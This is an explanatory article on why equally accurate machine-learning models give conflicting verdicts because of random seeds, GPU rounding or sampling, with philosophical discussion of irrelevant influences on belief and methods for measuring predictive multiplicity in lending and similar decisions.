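# How to treat an AI system's conflicting verdicts when the cause is a random seed or another arbitrary factor

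## Where divergent verdicts come from and which causes are arbitrary

Machine-learning models help decide who gets a loan, which patients receive closer monitoring and how risky it is to release a prisoner. A model's output on one such case, such as "approve" or "refuse", is its verdict. Developers train a model by having a computer adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of past examples. Training involves chance, so two models with the same training data and method can be equally accurate overall and still give opposite verdicts on the same person. A finished model can also give conflicting verdicts when someone asks it the same question twice.

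Suppose a lender trains a neural network ten times on its past loans to predict which applicants will repay. The training runs differ only in the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The ten models are almost equally accurate overall, but seven predict that a particular applicant will repay and three predict that she won't. If the lender had trained only one model, whether she got the loan would have depended on a seed that somebody typed in or that the software picked by default.

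The applicant is invented, but the same effect occurs with real credit data. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 500 networks with different seeds on a Taiwanese credit-default dataset. Accuracy averaged 82.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Within a sample of 24 of those models, 8.2 per cent of the test cases received conflicting verdicts. On a German credit dataset with only 800 records, the figure was 57 per cent. Equally accurate models can conflict because they make their mistakes on different people.

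### What a seed controls

A random number generator is a calculation that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long, patternless sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Training uses these numbers at several points, and Summers and Dinneen (2021) list the main ones in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. The software draws the weights' starting values at random and shuffles the training examples before each pass through them. In image work, it often alters the examples at random, for instance by flipping a picture left to right (data augmentation). Many training procedures also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them.

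In one experiment, the starting weights mattered about as much as the other sources of randomness in training. Summers and Dinneen varied one source at a time on a standard image-classification task, with 100 training runs for each. Whichever source they varied, two of the resulting models disagreed on between 10.5 and 10.7 per cent of test images, while accuracy stayed near 90 per cent. They then changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows and left everything else alone. After three passes through the data, two models that differed only by this change were about 41 and 31 per cent accurate. Both ended at about 90 per cent, and models that differed at the start by one such change disagreed on 10.6 per cent of images, as much as models with entirely different seeds.

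At each training step, the computer uses the current weights to calculate a small adjustment that would reduce the error, and the next step starts from the adjusted weights. A tiny difference in the weights therefore changes the adjustment slightly, which makes the difference larger at the next step. A neural network also has many different settings of its weights that fit the data about equally well, and an early difference can determine which of them a run ends up near. A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, has a single best solution under the usual training objective, and training leads to it from different starting points. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the one-bit experiment on linear models, no test verdicts changed. The instability appeared as soon as they added a single hidden layer. A lender that uses plain logistic regression with a standard solver may therefore never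 see a seed cause the seven-to-three split.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, examined when the deflection happens. They copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the copy's weights, and trained both onward with identical data order and augmentation. At the very start of training, changing one weight was enough to send the two copies to different solutions. The same change half a per cent of the way through training had much less effect. Summers and Dinneen's results nevertheless suggest that a developer could not secure consistent verdicts by controlling only the first moments of training. They kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, introduced randomness only afterwards, and still saw nearly the full spread in final accuracy. Kwok and colleagues applied a single disturbance, whereas ordinary chance keeps disturbing a run until it ends.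 Their main test also detects whether two networks have settled in separate regions of the space of possible weights, and networks in the same region can still differ on individual examples, which are what the applicant cares about.

The effect of the starting weights also depends on the rest of the training recipe. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the size of the starting weights and found that test accuracy ranged over 26.5 percentage points under one slow, simple form of training, but did not change under a well-tuned standard recipe. Because this result concerns accuracy and the scale of the weights, it doesn't show how many individual verdicts would change with the seed.

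### Randomness that a seed does not fix

Recording the seed can make a training run repeatable on an ordinary processor (CPU), but may not on a GPU, the type of chip that does most neural-network training. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that when every random choice was held constant, models trained on a CPU agreed on every case. On a GPU, the weights of supposedly identical runs diverged within 100 steps, and the finished models gave conflicting verdicts.

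These differences come from rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the two 0.4s are added first, they make 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which they finish depends on memory delays that differ between chip designs, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains. Software adds to the variation because some frameworks choose automatically among several algorithms as they run, as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) mentions. Developers can switch off some of this noise, which Summers and Dinneen report slows one common library by about 15 per cent, but those settings don't guarantee identical results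 across different types of GPU.

Rounding can also change the verdicts of a model whose weights are fixed. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, held the model, the records and the decision threshold fixed and varied only the arithmetic. If a lender approves every applicant whose score *s* is at least *t*, and a change of arithmetic shifts the score by *δ*, the verdict can flip only when |*s* − *t*| ≤ |*δ*|, which means the score was already very close to the threshold. Flips were rare. Across 204,204 verdicts on income, employment, mortgage and hospital records, a small language model gave exactly the same answers on three GPUs under strict 32-bit arithmetic. A faster and coarser number format, which some frameworks switch on by default, flipped 41 verdicts on one GPU and 39 on another. Of all the verdicts that flipped on either GPU, only 38 per cent flipped on both, so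 the hardware partly determined which people the format affected.

Heavier compression had a greater effect. When Zhang and Chu ran a larger language model in an 8-bit format on the employment records, it selected 54 per cent of people instead of 45 per cent. That configuration also rounds the weights and uses different software, so they do not attribute the change to arithmetic alone.

Language models can also give divergent verdicts because of deliberate randomness. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3, about three reruns in ten will end in refusal. An operator can turn this sampling off by always taking the most likely word, although rounding may still change the result when two words are almost equally likely.

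### Which causes are arbitrary

An arbitrary factor is something that influenced a verdict but has no bearing on whether the verdict is correct. The seed is the cleanest case, since nothing about the number 17 makes an applicant likelier to repay. Most of what goes into a model is harder to classify. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, sort developers' choices by what the developer knew when making them:

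- **Intentional** choices are deliberate, and the developer understands their effect. The lender might add a penalty during training for unequal error rates between groups.
- **Conventional** choices follow habit, convenience or a lack of alternatives, without knowledge of their effect. The lender might use a popular network design because everyone else does.
- **Arbitrary** choices have no predictable relationship to the finished model, and the developer can judge them only after training. The seed belongs here, and so do small, unmotivated variations in the training settings.

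Ganesh and colleagues add that few choices fall entirely into one class, which seems plausible. A lender may pick a network design partly because it did well in trials and partly because it came with the software.

Their division and the definition of an arbitrary factor do not always agree. A developer may accept a default training speed without thinking about it, but that speed can produce a worse model than another would, which affects whether verdicts are correct. A lender may choose its chips carefully on price, though the chip has nothing to do with repayment. An auditor judging whether the developer acted responsibly should ask what the developer knew, while someone judging what a particular verdict is worth should ask whether the factor carries any information about the case. Terminology also varies. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) reserves "arbitrary" for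 choices that nobody considered and uses "random" for choices that somebody purposely left to chance, so a lender that knowingly drew lots among its ten models would be choosing randomly.

New data, unlike a new seed, can be a relevant reason for a verdict to change. Suppose the lender retrains its model after adding last year's loans, in which many borrowers in the applicant's line of work defaulted, and the new model refuses her. The refusal may still be mistaken or unfair, but it results from evidence about people in her position. A changed objective is not arbitrary either. If the lender decides that a default costs it five times as much as a lost customer and trains the model accordingly, some borderline approvals will become refusals. The lender has revised its view of what a good verdict is, and the applicant or a regulator can dispute that view on its merits, which they could not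 do with a seed.

Still, some differences in data are due to luck. A borrower with an 80 per cent chance of repaying appears in the records only as "repaid" or "defaulted", and *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) treats the outcomes in a training set as one random draw from many equally plausible ones. Black, Leino and Fredrikson count the removal of one training record as arbitrary; on the Taiwanese data, that produced conflicting verdicts on 3.1 per cent of cases. A change in data seems arbitrary when it swaps one sample for another of the same kind, but not when it adds information, which gives the lender a reason to prefer the new model.

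How much a seed test can reveal depends on the type of model. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained models 100 times on simulated data and on the records of heart-attack patients. For neural networks, changing only the seed moved individual risk estimates about as much as drawing a new training sample. In other models, changing the seed understates how much verdicts can conflict. A simulation in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) used decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no splits. Ten thousand trees trained on the same data with different seeds and settings behaved alike, even where the two classes overlapped. Many more conflicts appeared when each tree was trained on its own fresh sample.

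### Training runs, reruns and versions

The applicant's seven-to-three split is a divergence between training runs. It involves ten separate models, each of which may give the same answer every time it is rerun. A divergence between reruns occurs when one trained model answers the same question differently with nothing changed, because of sampling or GPU arithmetic. Evidence of one kind of divergence is little help in detecting the other. A lender could run the applicant's file through a single model ten times, get ten approvals, and not know that three of the other nine models would refuse her.

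Successive versions of a model are the messiest case because an update can change a verdict for good reasons and arbitrary ones at once. When a lender replaces this year's model with next year's, it brings in newer loans and perhaps a new objective, but also a new seed and possibly new chips and software. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) points out that each update introduces a fresh set of choices, so verdicts can change even when the population of applicants has not. If the lender refuses an applicant in March and approves her in April, the cause may be better evidence or an arbitrary change. The lender can get some idea of which it was by retraining the *old* version on the old data with several new seeds. If her verdict changes then too, the new evidence may not be the explanation. Ganesh (2026), in *From Decisions to Multiplicity*, writes that far less is known about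 the effects of updates after deployment than about choices made during training.

### Predictive multiplicity and the Rashomon set

Breiman (2001) first named the phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. He had trained a small neural network 100 times, starting from new random weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) shifted attention from conflicting explanations to conflicting verdicts.

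Predictive multiplicity is the existence of models of about equal overall accuracy that give conflicting verdicts on individual cases. The Rashomon set makes "about equal" precise: it contains all models whose accuracy lies within a chosen margin of the best one. If *R*(*h*) is the error rate of a model *h*, *h*₀ is the best model in the family under consideration and *ε* is the margin, then the set is

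{ *h* : *R*(*h*) ≤ *R*(*h*₀) + *ε* }.

Someone has to choose the margin *ε*, and a wider margin admits more models and usually produces more conflicting verdicts. Marx and colleagues advise a margin wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would perform best in actual use. Ganesh and colleagues want developers to compare models on every measure they care about, so that a model with equal accuracy but much worse fairness would not count as equivalent.

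Accuracy limits how often two models in the set can disagree. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues give the ceiling as 2*R*(*h*₀) + *ε*, where *R*(*h*₀) is the best model's error rate and *ε* is the margin by which another model's error rate may exceed it. For a lender whose best model errs on 18 per cent of applicants, with a margin of one percentage point, the ceiling is 37 per cent.

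If all ten of the lender's models fall within the margin, they are a small sample from its Rashomon set, which also includes models that no change of seed would produce. Marx and colleagues searched directly for conflict among linear models for predicting reoffending. They found one that was only 1 per cent less accurate than the best model but reversed over 17 per cent of the best model's verdicts. Across all the competing models, the choice of model affected the verdicts on 44 per cent of people. Changing the seed hardly affects linear models, so finding no conflicting verdicts when the seed changes does not rule out predictive multiplicity.

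A large Rashomon set, meaning many models with similar accuracy, does not guarantee much conflict. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) compared many similarly accurate models of reoffending with different internal coefficients. The models' predictions for individual prisoners matched far more often than the theoretical worst case would suggest. The amount of conflict therefore has to be measured on the data at hand.

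## Whether learning that a seed decided a verdict should lower confidence in it

Suppose the lender deploys one of its ten models, which refuses the applicant. The lender then learns that seven of the other nine would have approved her and that the ten differ only in the seed. The lender has learned nothing new about her income or debts, so it isn't obvious that it should be any less sure she would default. Philosophers have long discussed the same problem in people, asking what someone should do when they discover that a belief depends on something with no bearing on its truth.

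### Cohen's worry

In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work because, as he recounts in *Paradoxes of Conviction* (Cohen 2000), leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to separate analytic truths, which hold by the meanings of words alone ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which depend on something more. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, denied that anyone could draw this distinction. Cohen studied Quine's arguments hard and judged them bad. But he noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly agreed with Quine, and he could not believe this was an accident. In some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and having gone there is no reason to think the distinction sound.

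Cohen argued that it is irrational to believe one thing rather than a rival without good reason, and that a person lacks good reason if she cannot justifiably think her grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival. Many people can see that they hold one view instead of another because of their upbringing, not because they have better grounds, so those beliefs seem irrational. Cohen was not sure that the argument was sound, but he found it hard to fault.

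The argument does not apply when one view has better grounds than the other. Someone raised to believe the earth is round would have believed it flat if flat-earthers had raised him, but he can point to overwhelming evidence that it is round. When two models differ only in the seed, neither has better grounds for its verdict.

A rival verdict can matter even if no one has produced it. Cohen imagined twins separated at birth, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic, who each realise that they would hold the other's faith if they had swapped homes. He thought a plausible story about a hypothetical twin should trouble a person as much as a real one. A lender that trains a single model is in the position of the person without a twin. It lacks the other nine verdicts, which might have agreed or conflicted with the first, only because nobody trained the other models.

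### Luck, disagreement and permissivism

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that the origin of a conviction is no reason to give it up. If the arguments for it were good, they still are, and the believer can "count it as a piece of luck" that her upbringing inclined her towards them (quoted in Vavova 2016, *Irrelevant Influences*). Vavova objects that this would let people ignore the most damning evidence of their own errors. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though hypnosis has nothing to do with which city is the capital. Dworkin's reply seems to offer the lender little in any case, because he was defending moral convictions and accepted that some causal test suits beliefs about the physical world. Whether a borrower repays is much closer to a question about the physical world than to one about justice.

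In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) points out that some explanations of a belief also state its grounds. A person may believe that a friend's baby is a boy because she remembers being told so, and the memory both causes and justifies the belief. An applicant's heavy debts could likewise both cause and justify a refusal, while a seed could only cause one. But White doubts that irrelevant causes are a problem separate from disagreement. On Vavova's account of White's argument, Cohen should be troubled that intelligent people disagree with him, or would if they existed, and how he came by his view adds nothing to that concern.

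Vavova answers that disagreement and irrelevant influence often occur together but are different kinds of evidence of error. If a dictator brainwashed a whole population into the same belief, the lack of dissent would not be reassuring. Likewise, ten of the lender's models trained on the same faulty records may all agree and all be wrong.

Another reply depends on permissivism, the view that one body of evidence sometimes allows more than one rational opinion. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, gives the example of palaeontologists who share the same evidence but disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. They may weigh the evidence by different but reasonable standards. If so, a person whose upbringing gave her one reasonable set of standards has a rational belief, and she would also have had one if her upbringing had given her another reasonable set.

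Schoenfield describes a student who solves a logic problem and then learns that her teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to slip a reason-distorting drug into her coffee. The student should clearly lose confidence. Schoenfield thinks this is because her answer may be irrational, not because it may be false. To judge the chance of falsehood fairly, the student would have to set aside her own reasoning about the problem. Anyone who did that on a permissive question would see two rational answers and have no reason to expect that they had picked the true one. They would then have to give up their opinion even if no drug, school or upbringing had influenced it, so nobody could hold an opinion on a permissive question. Schoenfield concludes that irrelevant influences on permissive questions need not cause a significant loss of confidence. She is less sure about Cohen himself, because he arrived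 at Oxford with standards already formed, and the belief he acquired there may have conflicted with them.

The lender cannot easily use this defence, because it works only from the believer's own point of view. Schoenfield's believer keeps her opinion because she trusts her own standards more than the alternatives. Schoenfield also discusses a choice between studying the evidence and taking a randomly selected pill that induces one belief or the other. She grants that the two options may look equally good from a neutral standpoint, though not from the believer's own. The lender is in something like that neutral position, because it has no standards of its own that favour one of its ten models, and it picked the deployed model much as one might pick a pill at random.

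### Possible error and probable error

Vavova begins her own answer with an invented experiment, which she calls Primed. A participant who knows nothing about pet therapy watches a short video and then reads some data on its use for chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince her that it helps, and she goes home with a puppy for her grandmother. The experimenters then email her to explain that the video contained subliminal cues for half the participants, and that everyone who received the cues read the data as the cues suggested. They will not tell her which half she was in.

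The participant can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been in the half that wasn't primed. An experimenter, however, could reasonably say "how lucky that I wasn't primed". Both know that somebody might have primed them, but only the participant has evidence that makes it probable, at about 50 per cent. Vavova draws the same contrast with two conversations over coffee. In one, a friend remarks that they might both be brains in vats. In the other, the friend confesses to having tossed a coin the day before to decide whether to put the listener's brain in a vat. Only the confession is evidence that this has happened, since the remark just mentions a possibility that was there all along.

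Vavova's Good Independent Reason Principle reflects this contrast. Under the principle, to the extent that a person has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about a claim, she must adjust her confidence in it accordingly, as well as she can. Being "mistaken" here includes being irrational, overconfident or unreliable as well as believing something false. "Independent" means that she must set aside the claim and the arguments and evidence that led her to it. The principle does not fix the size of the adjustment, or even its direction. A 70 per cent chance of having been primed should worry the participant more than a 30 per cent chance, and someone who does not know how an influence affected her may be unable to correct for it.

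A stricter principle would tell people to lose confidence unless they had independent reason to think they were not mistaken. Vavova rejects it because it leads to general scepticism. To rule out being a brain in a vat, a person would need some belief that this possibility did not also put in doubt, and there is none. Her own principle applies only when there is positive evidence of error, so people can keep their confidence in most of their beliefs even though irrelevant factors have influenced nearly all of them.

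Whether the principle requires Cohen to lose confidence depends on the details. He thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers, yet the choice of school seemed to affect which side a student took. If there is a fact about the analytic/synthetic distinction, the students of one school are wrong about it, and he has no reason outside the dispute to think they are Harvard's. On this description, Vavova thinks he should lose confidence. But if he had known that Quine was very charismatic, that A. J. Ayer, Quine's Oxford counterpart, was a bore, and that students tend to follow charismatic teachers, he would have had an independent reason to suspect the other side more than his own. He could then have kept his belief.

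### The principle applied to the lender

Applying Vavova's principle to the lender goes beyond her paper, which does not discuss machine learning. If the lender knows only that its software used a random seed, it has no particular reason to doubt a verdict and is in the experimenter's position. Every neural network starts from some seed, just as everyone grows up somewhere, and all the other seeds might have led to the same answer. Once the lender learns that seven of the nine other models contradict the refusal, its position is much closer to the participant's. The models are about equally accurate, as Cohen took the two universities to be, and the applicant would either repay or not, so either seven or three of the ten models are wrong about her.

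The requirement of independence means the lender can't argue that its deployed model must be one of those that judged the applicant correctly because it gave her a very high risk score. The other runs have put that score in doubt, so the argument has the same fault as the participant's belief that she can't have been primed. The lender could discount some of the models for a reason unconnected with this applicant, such as evidence in a log that their training was cut short. A slight difference in test scores is a weaker reason, because test scores also vary by chance from seed to seed.

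Information about other seeds can raise or lower the lender's confidence in a verdict, even though the model's known accuracy already includes any errors due to an unlucky seed, because that accuracy is an average over different kinds of applicant. Suppose that 90 per cent of the people whom the model rates as 90 per cent likely to repay do repay. All ten models might agree on four-fifths of these people, who repay at a rate of 95 per cent, and split on the remaining fifth, who repay at a rate of 70 per cent. The overall rate would still be 90 per cent, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, but the lender would do better to use 70 per cent for someone in the split group and 95 per cent for everybody else.

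The lender is better placed than Cohen to find out how much luck mattered, because a developer can retrain the model with different seeds and count how often each verdict comes up. Cohen could not repeat 1961 a hundred times to count how often he would come to believe in the analytic/synthetic distinction.

### From a count of runs to a probability

If seven of ten runs predict that the applicant will repay, the natural estimate of her chance of repaying is 0.7. The estimate is justified if the share of runs is calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of borrowers repay in cases where 70 per cent of runs predict repayment. The estimate is the same whichever run the lender deployed, so the lender should be about 70 per cent confident in the deployed model's prediction if it was repayment, and only about 30 per cent confident if it was default. Ten runs are a small sample, though, and a standard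 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run share is about 0.4 to 0.9.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) give some evidence in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that such shares can be calibrated. They trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data, with different starting weights or a different order of examples, and compared how often the two models disagreed with how often one of them erred. The error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. The two rates were almost as close when the networks had just 2,000 training images and error rates as high as 50 or 60 per cent. A developer could therefore estimate a model's error rate from a second training run and a set of unlabelled images.

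Calibration would explain the match. Take the cases on which a share *q* of runs predicts repayment. Two fresh runs disagree when one predicts repayment and the other default, which has probability

*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

If the share is calibrated, these borrowers repay with probability *q*. A single run wrongly predicts repayment with probability *q*(1 − *q*) and wrongly predicts default with probability (1 − *q*)*q*, so its total chance of error is again 2*q*(1 − *q*). For a share of 0.7, the chance of disagreement and the chance of error are both 0.42, and averaging over all cases gives equal overall rates. Jiang and colleagues prove this for any number of possible answers and any source of randomness in training. They observed calibrated shares in their experiments but did not prove that training produces them.

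Disagreement and error can occur at the same overall rate even if the shares are wrong, because shares that are too extreme in one group of cases can offset shares that are too moderate in another. A lender that found the two rates equal would still not know whether 0.7 was right for this applicant.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) make a more basic objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They show that the disagreement rate is the error rate one would expect if the models' combined probabilities were correct, so the theorem follows almost immediately from its assumption. Using it on new data is circular, because a developer needs the right answers to check whether the shares are calibrated on that data, and the method was supposed to make those answers unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reviewing the criticism.

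Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration gets worse as the models in an ensemble (a group of models whose outputs are combined) disagree more, even on data like the training data. This is a problem for the lender, which most wants a number when its models disagree. The figure of 0.7 is a reasonable starting point, but it needs checking.

There is even less reason to trust the share of runs that agree when the data change. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches of the same seven kinds of object and tested them on the other styles. For networks first trained on a large general collection of images, disagreement roughly matched error in most combinations. It did not match when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. Without labelled pictures, a developer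 could not have been sure which combinations would fail. A lender whose models were trained on data from boom years would have the same difficulty in a recession, when the runs might still agree even as borrowers stopped repaying.

To check the shares for ordinary conditions, the lender can take past loans that it kept out of training, group them by the share of runs that predicted repayment, and count how many borrowers in each group repaid. If 62 per cent repaid in the group where seven in ten runs predicted repayment, then 0.62 is a better estimate of the chance of repayment than 0.7. This check is limited because a lender usually learns whether people repaid only if it approved them, and the applicants it refused might have repaid at a different rate.

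### Why unanimous runs are weak confirmation

Now suppose all ten models predict repayment. If ten advisers worked from separate evidence, made independent errors and were each right 82 per cent of the time, they would all be wrong in about one case in 28 million (0.18¹⁰). Agreement among the ten models is much weaker evidence, because they were trained on the same records. If a clerk at one branch had entered late payments as defaults, a model trained with any seed could underestimate how likely that branch's customers are to repay.

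The Taiwanese credit results of Black, Leino and Fredrikson show that shared error can be large. The networks erred on 18 per cent of cases, but 24 of them conflicted on only 8.2 per cent. Even if a network had been wrong on every contested case, that would explain only 8.2 points of its error rate. The other 9.8 points must come from cases on which all 24 networks gave the same wrong verdict. Since the networks were unanimous on 91.8 per cent of cases, more than one unanimous verdict in ten was wrong (9.8 ÷ 91.8 = 10.7 per cent). On this dataset, a vote of 24 to 0 therefore warranted a confidence of less than 0.9 on average, rather than the certainty implied by reading the vote share as a probability.

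The same figures show that disagreement and error do not match everywhere. Any two of the 24 networks disagreed on at most 8.2 per cent of cases, so their error rate was more than twice their rate of disagreement, compared with a factor of 1.3 in the image experiments. Part of the reason may be chance, which affects whether a borrower defaults much more than it affects the correct label for a photograph. An unlucky default makes every model that predicted repayment wrong at once.

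Jiang and colleagues found some direct evidence that runs agree too much when they share training data. When they trained the two networks in a pair on separate halves of the data, the error rate was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate, compared with 1 to 1.3 times for pairs trained on the same data. The difference is modest, but both halves came from one collection of images labelled in the same way, so splitting the data would not expose a mistake that ran through the whole collection.

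When all the runs agree, the lender has good evidence that the seed did not decide the verdict. To find out whether the verdict is right, the lender needs evidence that could reveal whether the shared records are misleading, such as later repayments, a fresh sample of borrowers, or a review by someone with information the models never had.

### Questions with more than one acceptable answer

Whether a borrower repays is a matter of fact, so if two predictions conflict, one must be wrong. People also ask language models questions for which it is less clear that one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. Suppose a parent asks ten models, trained with different seeds, whether it is permissible to read a teenage child's private messages, and seven of the ten answers are yes.

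Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, considers how an AI system should decide when the people it affects disagree. If two people disagree about whether a cinema is open, their opinions are evidence, and a system with no other evidence might put the chance that it is open at one half. If one wants to ski on holiday and the other wants to snorkel, there is no truth to estimate, and the system should look for a fair compromise. Moral disagreement is harder because it is not obvious which approach fits. A system could use people's moral opinions as evidence, seek a compromise between them, or apply a moral theory or an agreed principle and largely ignore who thinks what.

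Robinson's cases concern disagreement between people. A compromise between two holidaymakers gives weight to each because both have to live with the result. Training runs have no such stake, so the fact that three of them gave a different answer is no reason to move partway towards it. The split is also hard to use as evidence. The lender can check its shares against repayments, but a contested moral question has no agreed answers to check against. If seven runs in ten classify an act as permissible, that does not make it 70 per cent likely to be permissible.

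If both answers are acceptable, a seed may have selected one of them without any model being mistaken. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions exist. Cohen discusses an example from the political theorist Brian Barry, in which two people see the same play, agree about its merits and faults, and reach different verdicts because they weigh them differently. Barry saw nothing irrational in this. Cohen thought it peculiar for them to keep disagreeing once both attributed the disagreement to their backgrounds and not to better judgment. Permissivists, who think such questions do exist, can reply that each playgoer may be applying reasonable standards. Schoenfield suggests in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?* that, on some views, the philosophical dispute is close to merely verbal.

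Inconsistency can be a fault even when each answer would be acceptable by itself. On Schoenfield's version of permissivism, different standards may support different answers, but no single set of standards supports both an answer and its opposite. If a company switches from one model to another and tells two parents in the same situation opposite things, it may be able to defend each reply, but no single set of reasons would justify the difference. The harm may be slight with private advice. It is more serious when a verdict brings a benefit or a penalty, as when a model marks essays or decides which posts to remove, because two people with equal claims are then treated unequally for no reason anyone could give them.

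A conflicting verdict may also be a plain mistake. Vavova points out that someone can violate her own standards even on a question that allows several rational answers, and Schoenfield's doubt about Cohen was of this kind. Their discussions suggest that a developer could check whether related verdicts change together, though neither proposes this for machines. If a model that permits reading the messages also tends to permit reading a diary or tracking a phone, and its exceptions follow some pattern, the seed may have led to a different but coherent standard. If only the one verdict changes, an error is more likely. A finished model that contradicts itself when rerun is even more suspect, since its weights are the same both times.

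Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that the importance of irrelevant factors isn't limited to whether they undermine a belief. In the parent's case, the split affects how the system should word its answer. A flat "no, that is impermissible" would mislead if the opposite answer was equally defensible and a different seed would have produced it. The parent would learn more from an answer that set out the considerations on each side and made clear that reasonable people weigh them differently.

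## Measuring how much verdicts depend on arbitrary choices

The lender's ten models split seven to three over one applicant. To learn how many other applicants are in her position, the lender needs a procedure that it can describe and repeat, because the answer depends on which models enter the count. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Fix an accuracy margin, meaning how far below the best model another model may fall and still count as comparable.
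2. Choose what to vary between training runs, such as the seed, the settings or the training records.
3. Train the models.
4. Discard the models that fall below the margin.
5. Score each case by how the remaining models split on it.
6. Score the dataset by how many cases are split and how evenly.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues recommend this procedure in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, partly to help companies meet the Act's accuracy rules. The procedure's main advantage is that it works for any kind of model, as long as the developer can retrain it.

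### Setting the margin

The margin should be wide enough to include every model that the developer can't reliably tell apart from the best one. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, suggest matching the margin to the uncertainty in the best model's performance, which a developer can estimate by resampling the data. If the lender's best model is right on 82 per cent of 2,000 test cases, that figure has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points because of chance in which cases were in the test set. A margin of one or two points would then be reasonable.

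Some published margins are much wider. In one experiment on employment records, Frohnapfel and colleagues used a margin of ten percentage points for decision trees and two for neural networks. Their best tree was right 77.6 per cent of the time, so a tree that was right 67.6 per cent of the time would still have qualified. Few lenders would hesitate to choose the more accurate of two models that far apart, so a margin this wide can make verdicts look more arbitrary than the developer's real choice was.

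A developer who compares different ways of preparing the data should hold all the resulting models to the same standard. Suppose the lender wants to know which way of filling in missing incomes leads to fewer conflicting verdicts. If the best model on each version of the data set the pass mark for that version, a difference in conflict might come from the pass mark rather than from how the incomes were filled in. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) therefore argues for one fixed pass mark per task. It found that, with data on people's incomes, the method of filling gaps could move multiplicity from 14 to 24 per cent.

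They also found that, under a fixed pass mark, data in which the two classes overlap more tends to produce less conflict. They proved this for a simplified case in which two datasets differ in a single record. More models fail on the harder data, and the few that pass have less room to differ. An auditor who sees a low conflict figure should therefore also ask for the accuracy figures, since the developer may have reduced conflict by making the task harder.

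### Choosing what to vary

A seed controls several random choices, and some can cause more conflict than others. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues trained sets of 100 neural networks. The networks in each set differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the data, only in the dropout pattern, or in all three. On three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights generally produced the most conflict, and varying all three at once added little.

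The three sources had much more similar effects on two image datasets, which fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that it hardly mattered which source they varied. The lender's records are tabular, so the lender would probably miss conflicts if it kept the starting weights fixed and only reshuffled its loans.

Varying the training records measures something broader than the effect of a seed. A lender should change only the seed to find out whether it decided a verdict. If the lender also wants to know whether the verdict would stay the same with another equally good sample of past borrowers, it has to change the sample as well. It makes sense to report the two results separately.

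### Scoring one case

Suppose *m* models remain after step 4, of which *n*₁ approve the applicant and *n*₀ refuse her. Frohnapfel and colleagues define the conflict ratio as the share of models on the minority side:

*c* = min(*n*₁, *n*₀) / *m*.

The share of models that give the minority verdict runs from 0, when the models are unanimous, to 0.5, when they split evenly. For a split of seven to three, it is 3/10 = 0.3.

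Pairwise disagreement, which Apicella and colleagues calculate for each case, is the share of all pairs of models that give different verdicts. There are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, and *n*₁*n*₀ of them consist of one model that approves and one that refuses, so

*d* = 2*n*₁*n*₀ / (*m*(*m* − 1)).

Self-consistency is the chance that two models from repeated training runs agree. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, introduced it for models trained on different samples of the data, and they estimate it as

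*SC* = 1 − 2*n*₁*n*₀ / (*m*(*m* − 1)) = 1 − *d*.

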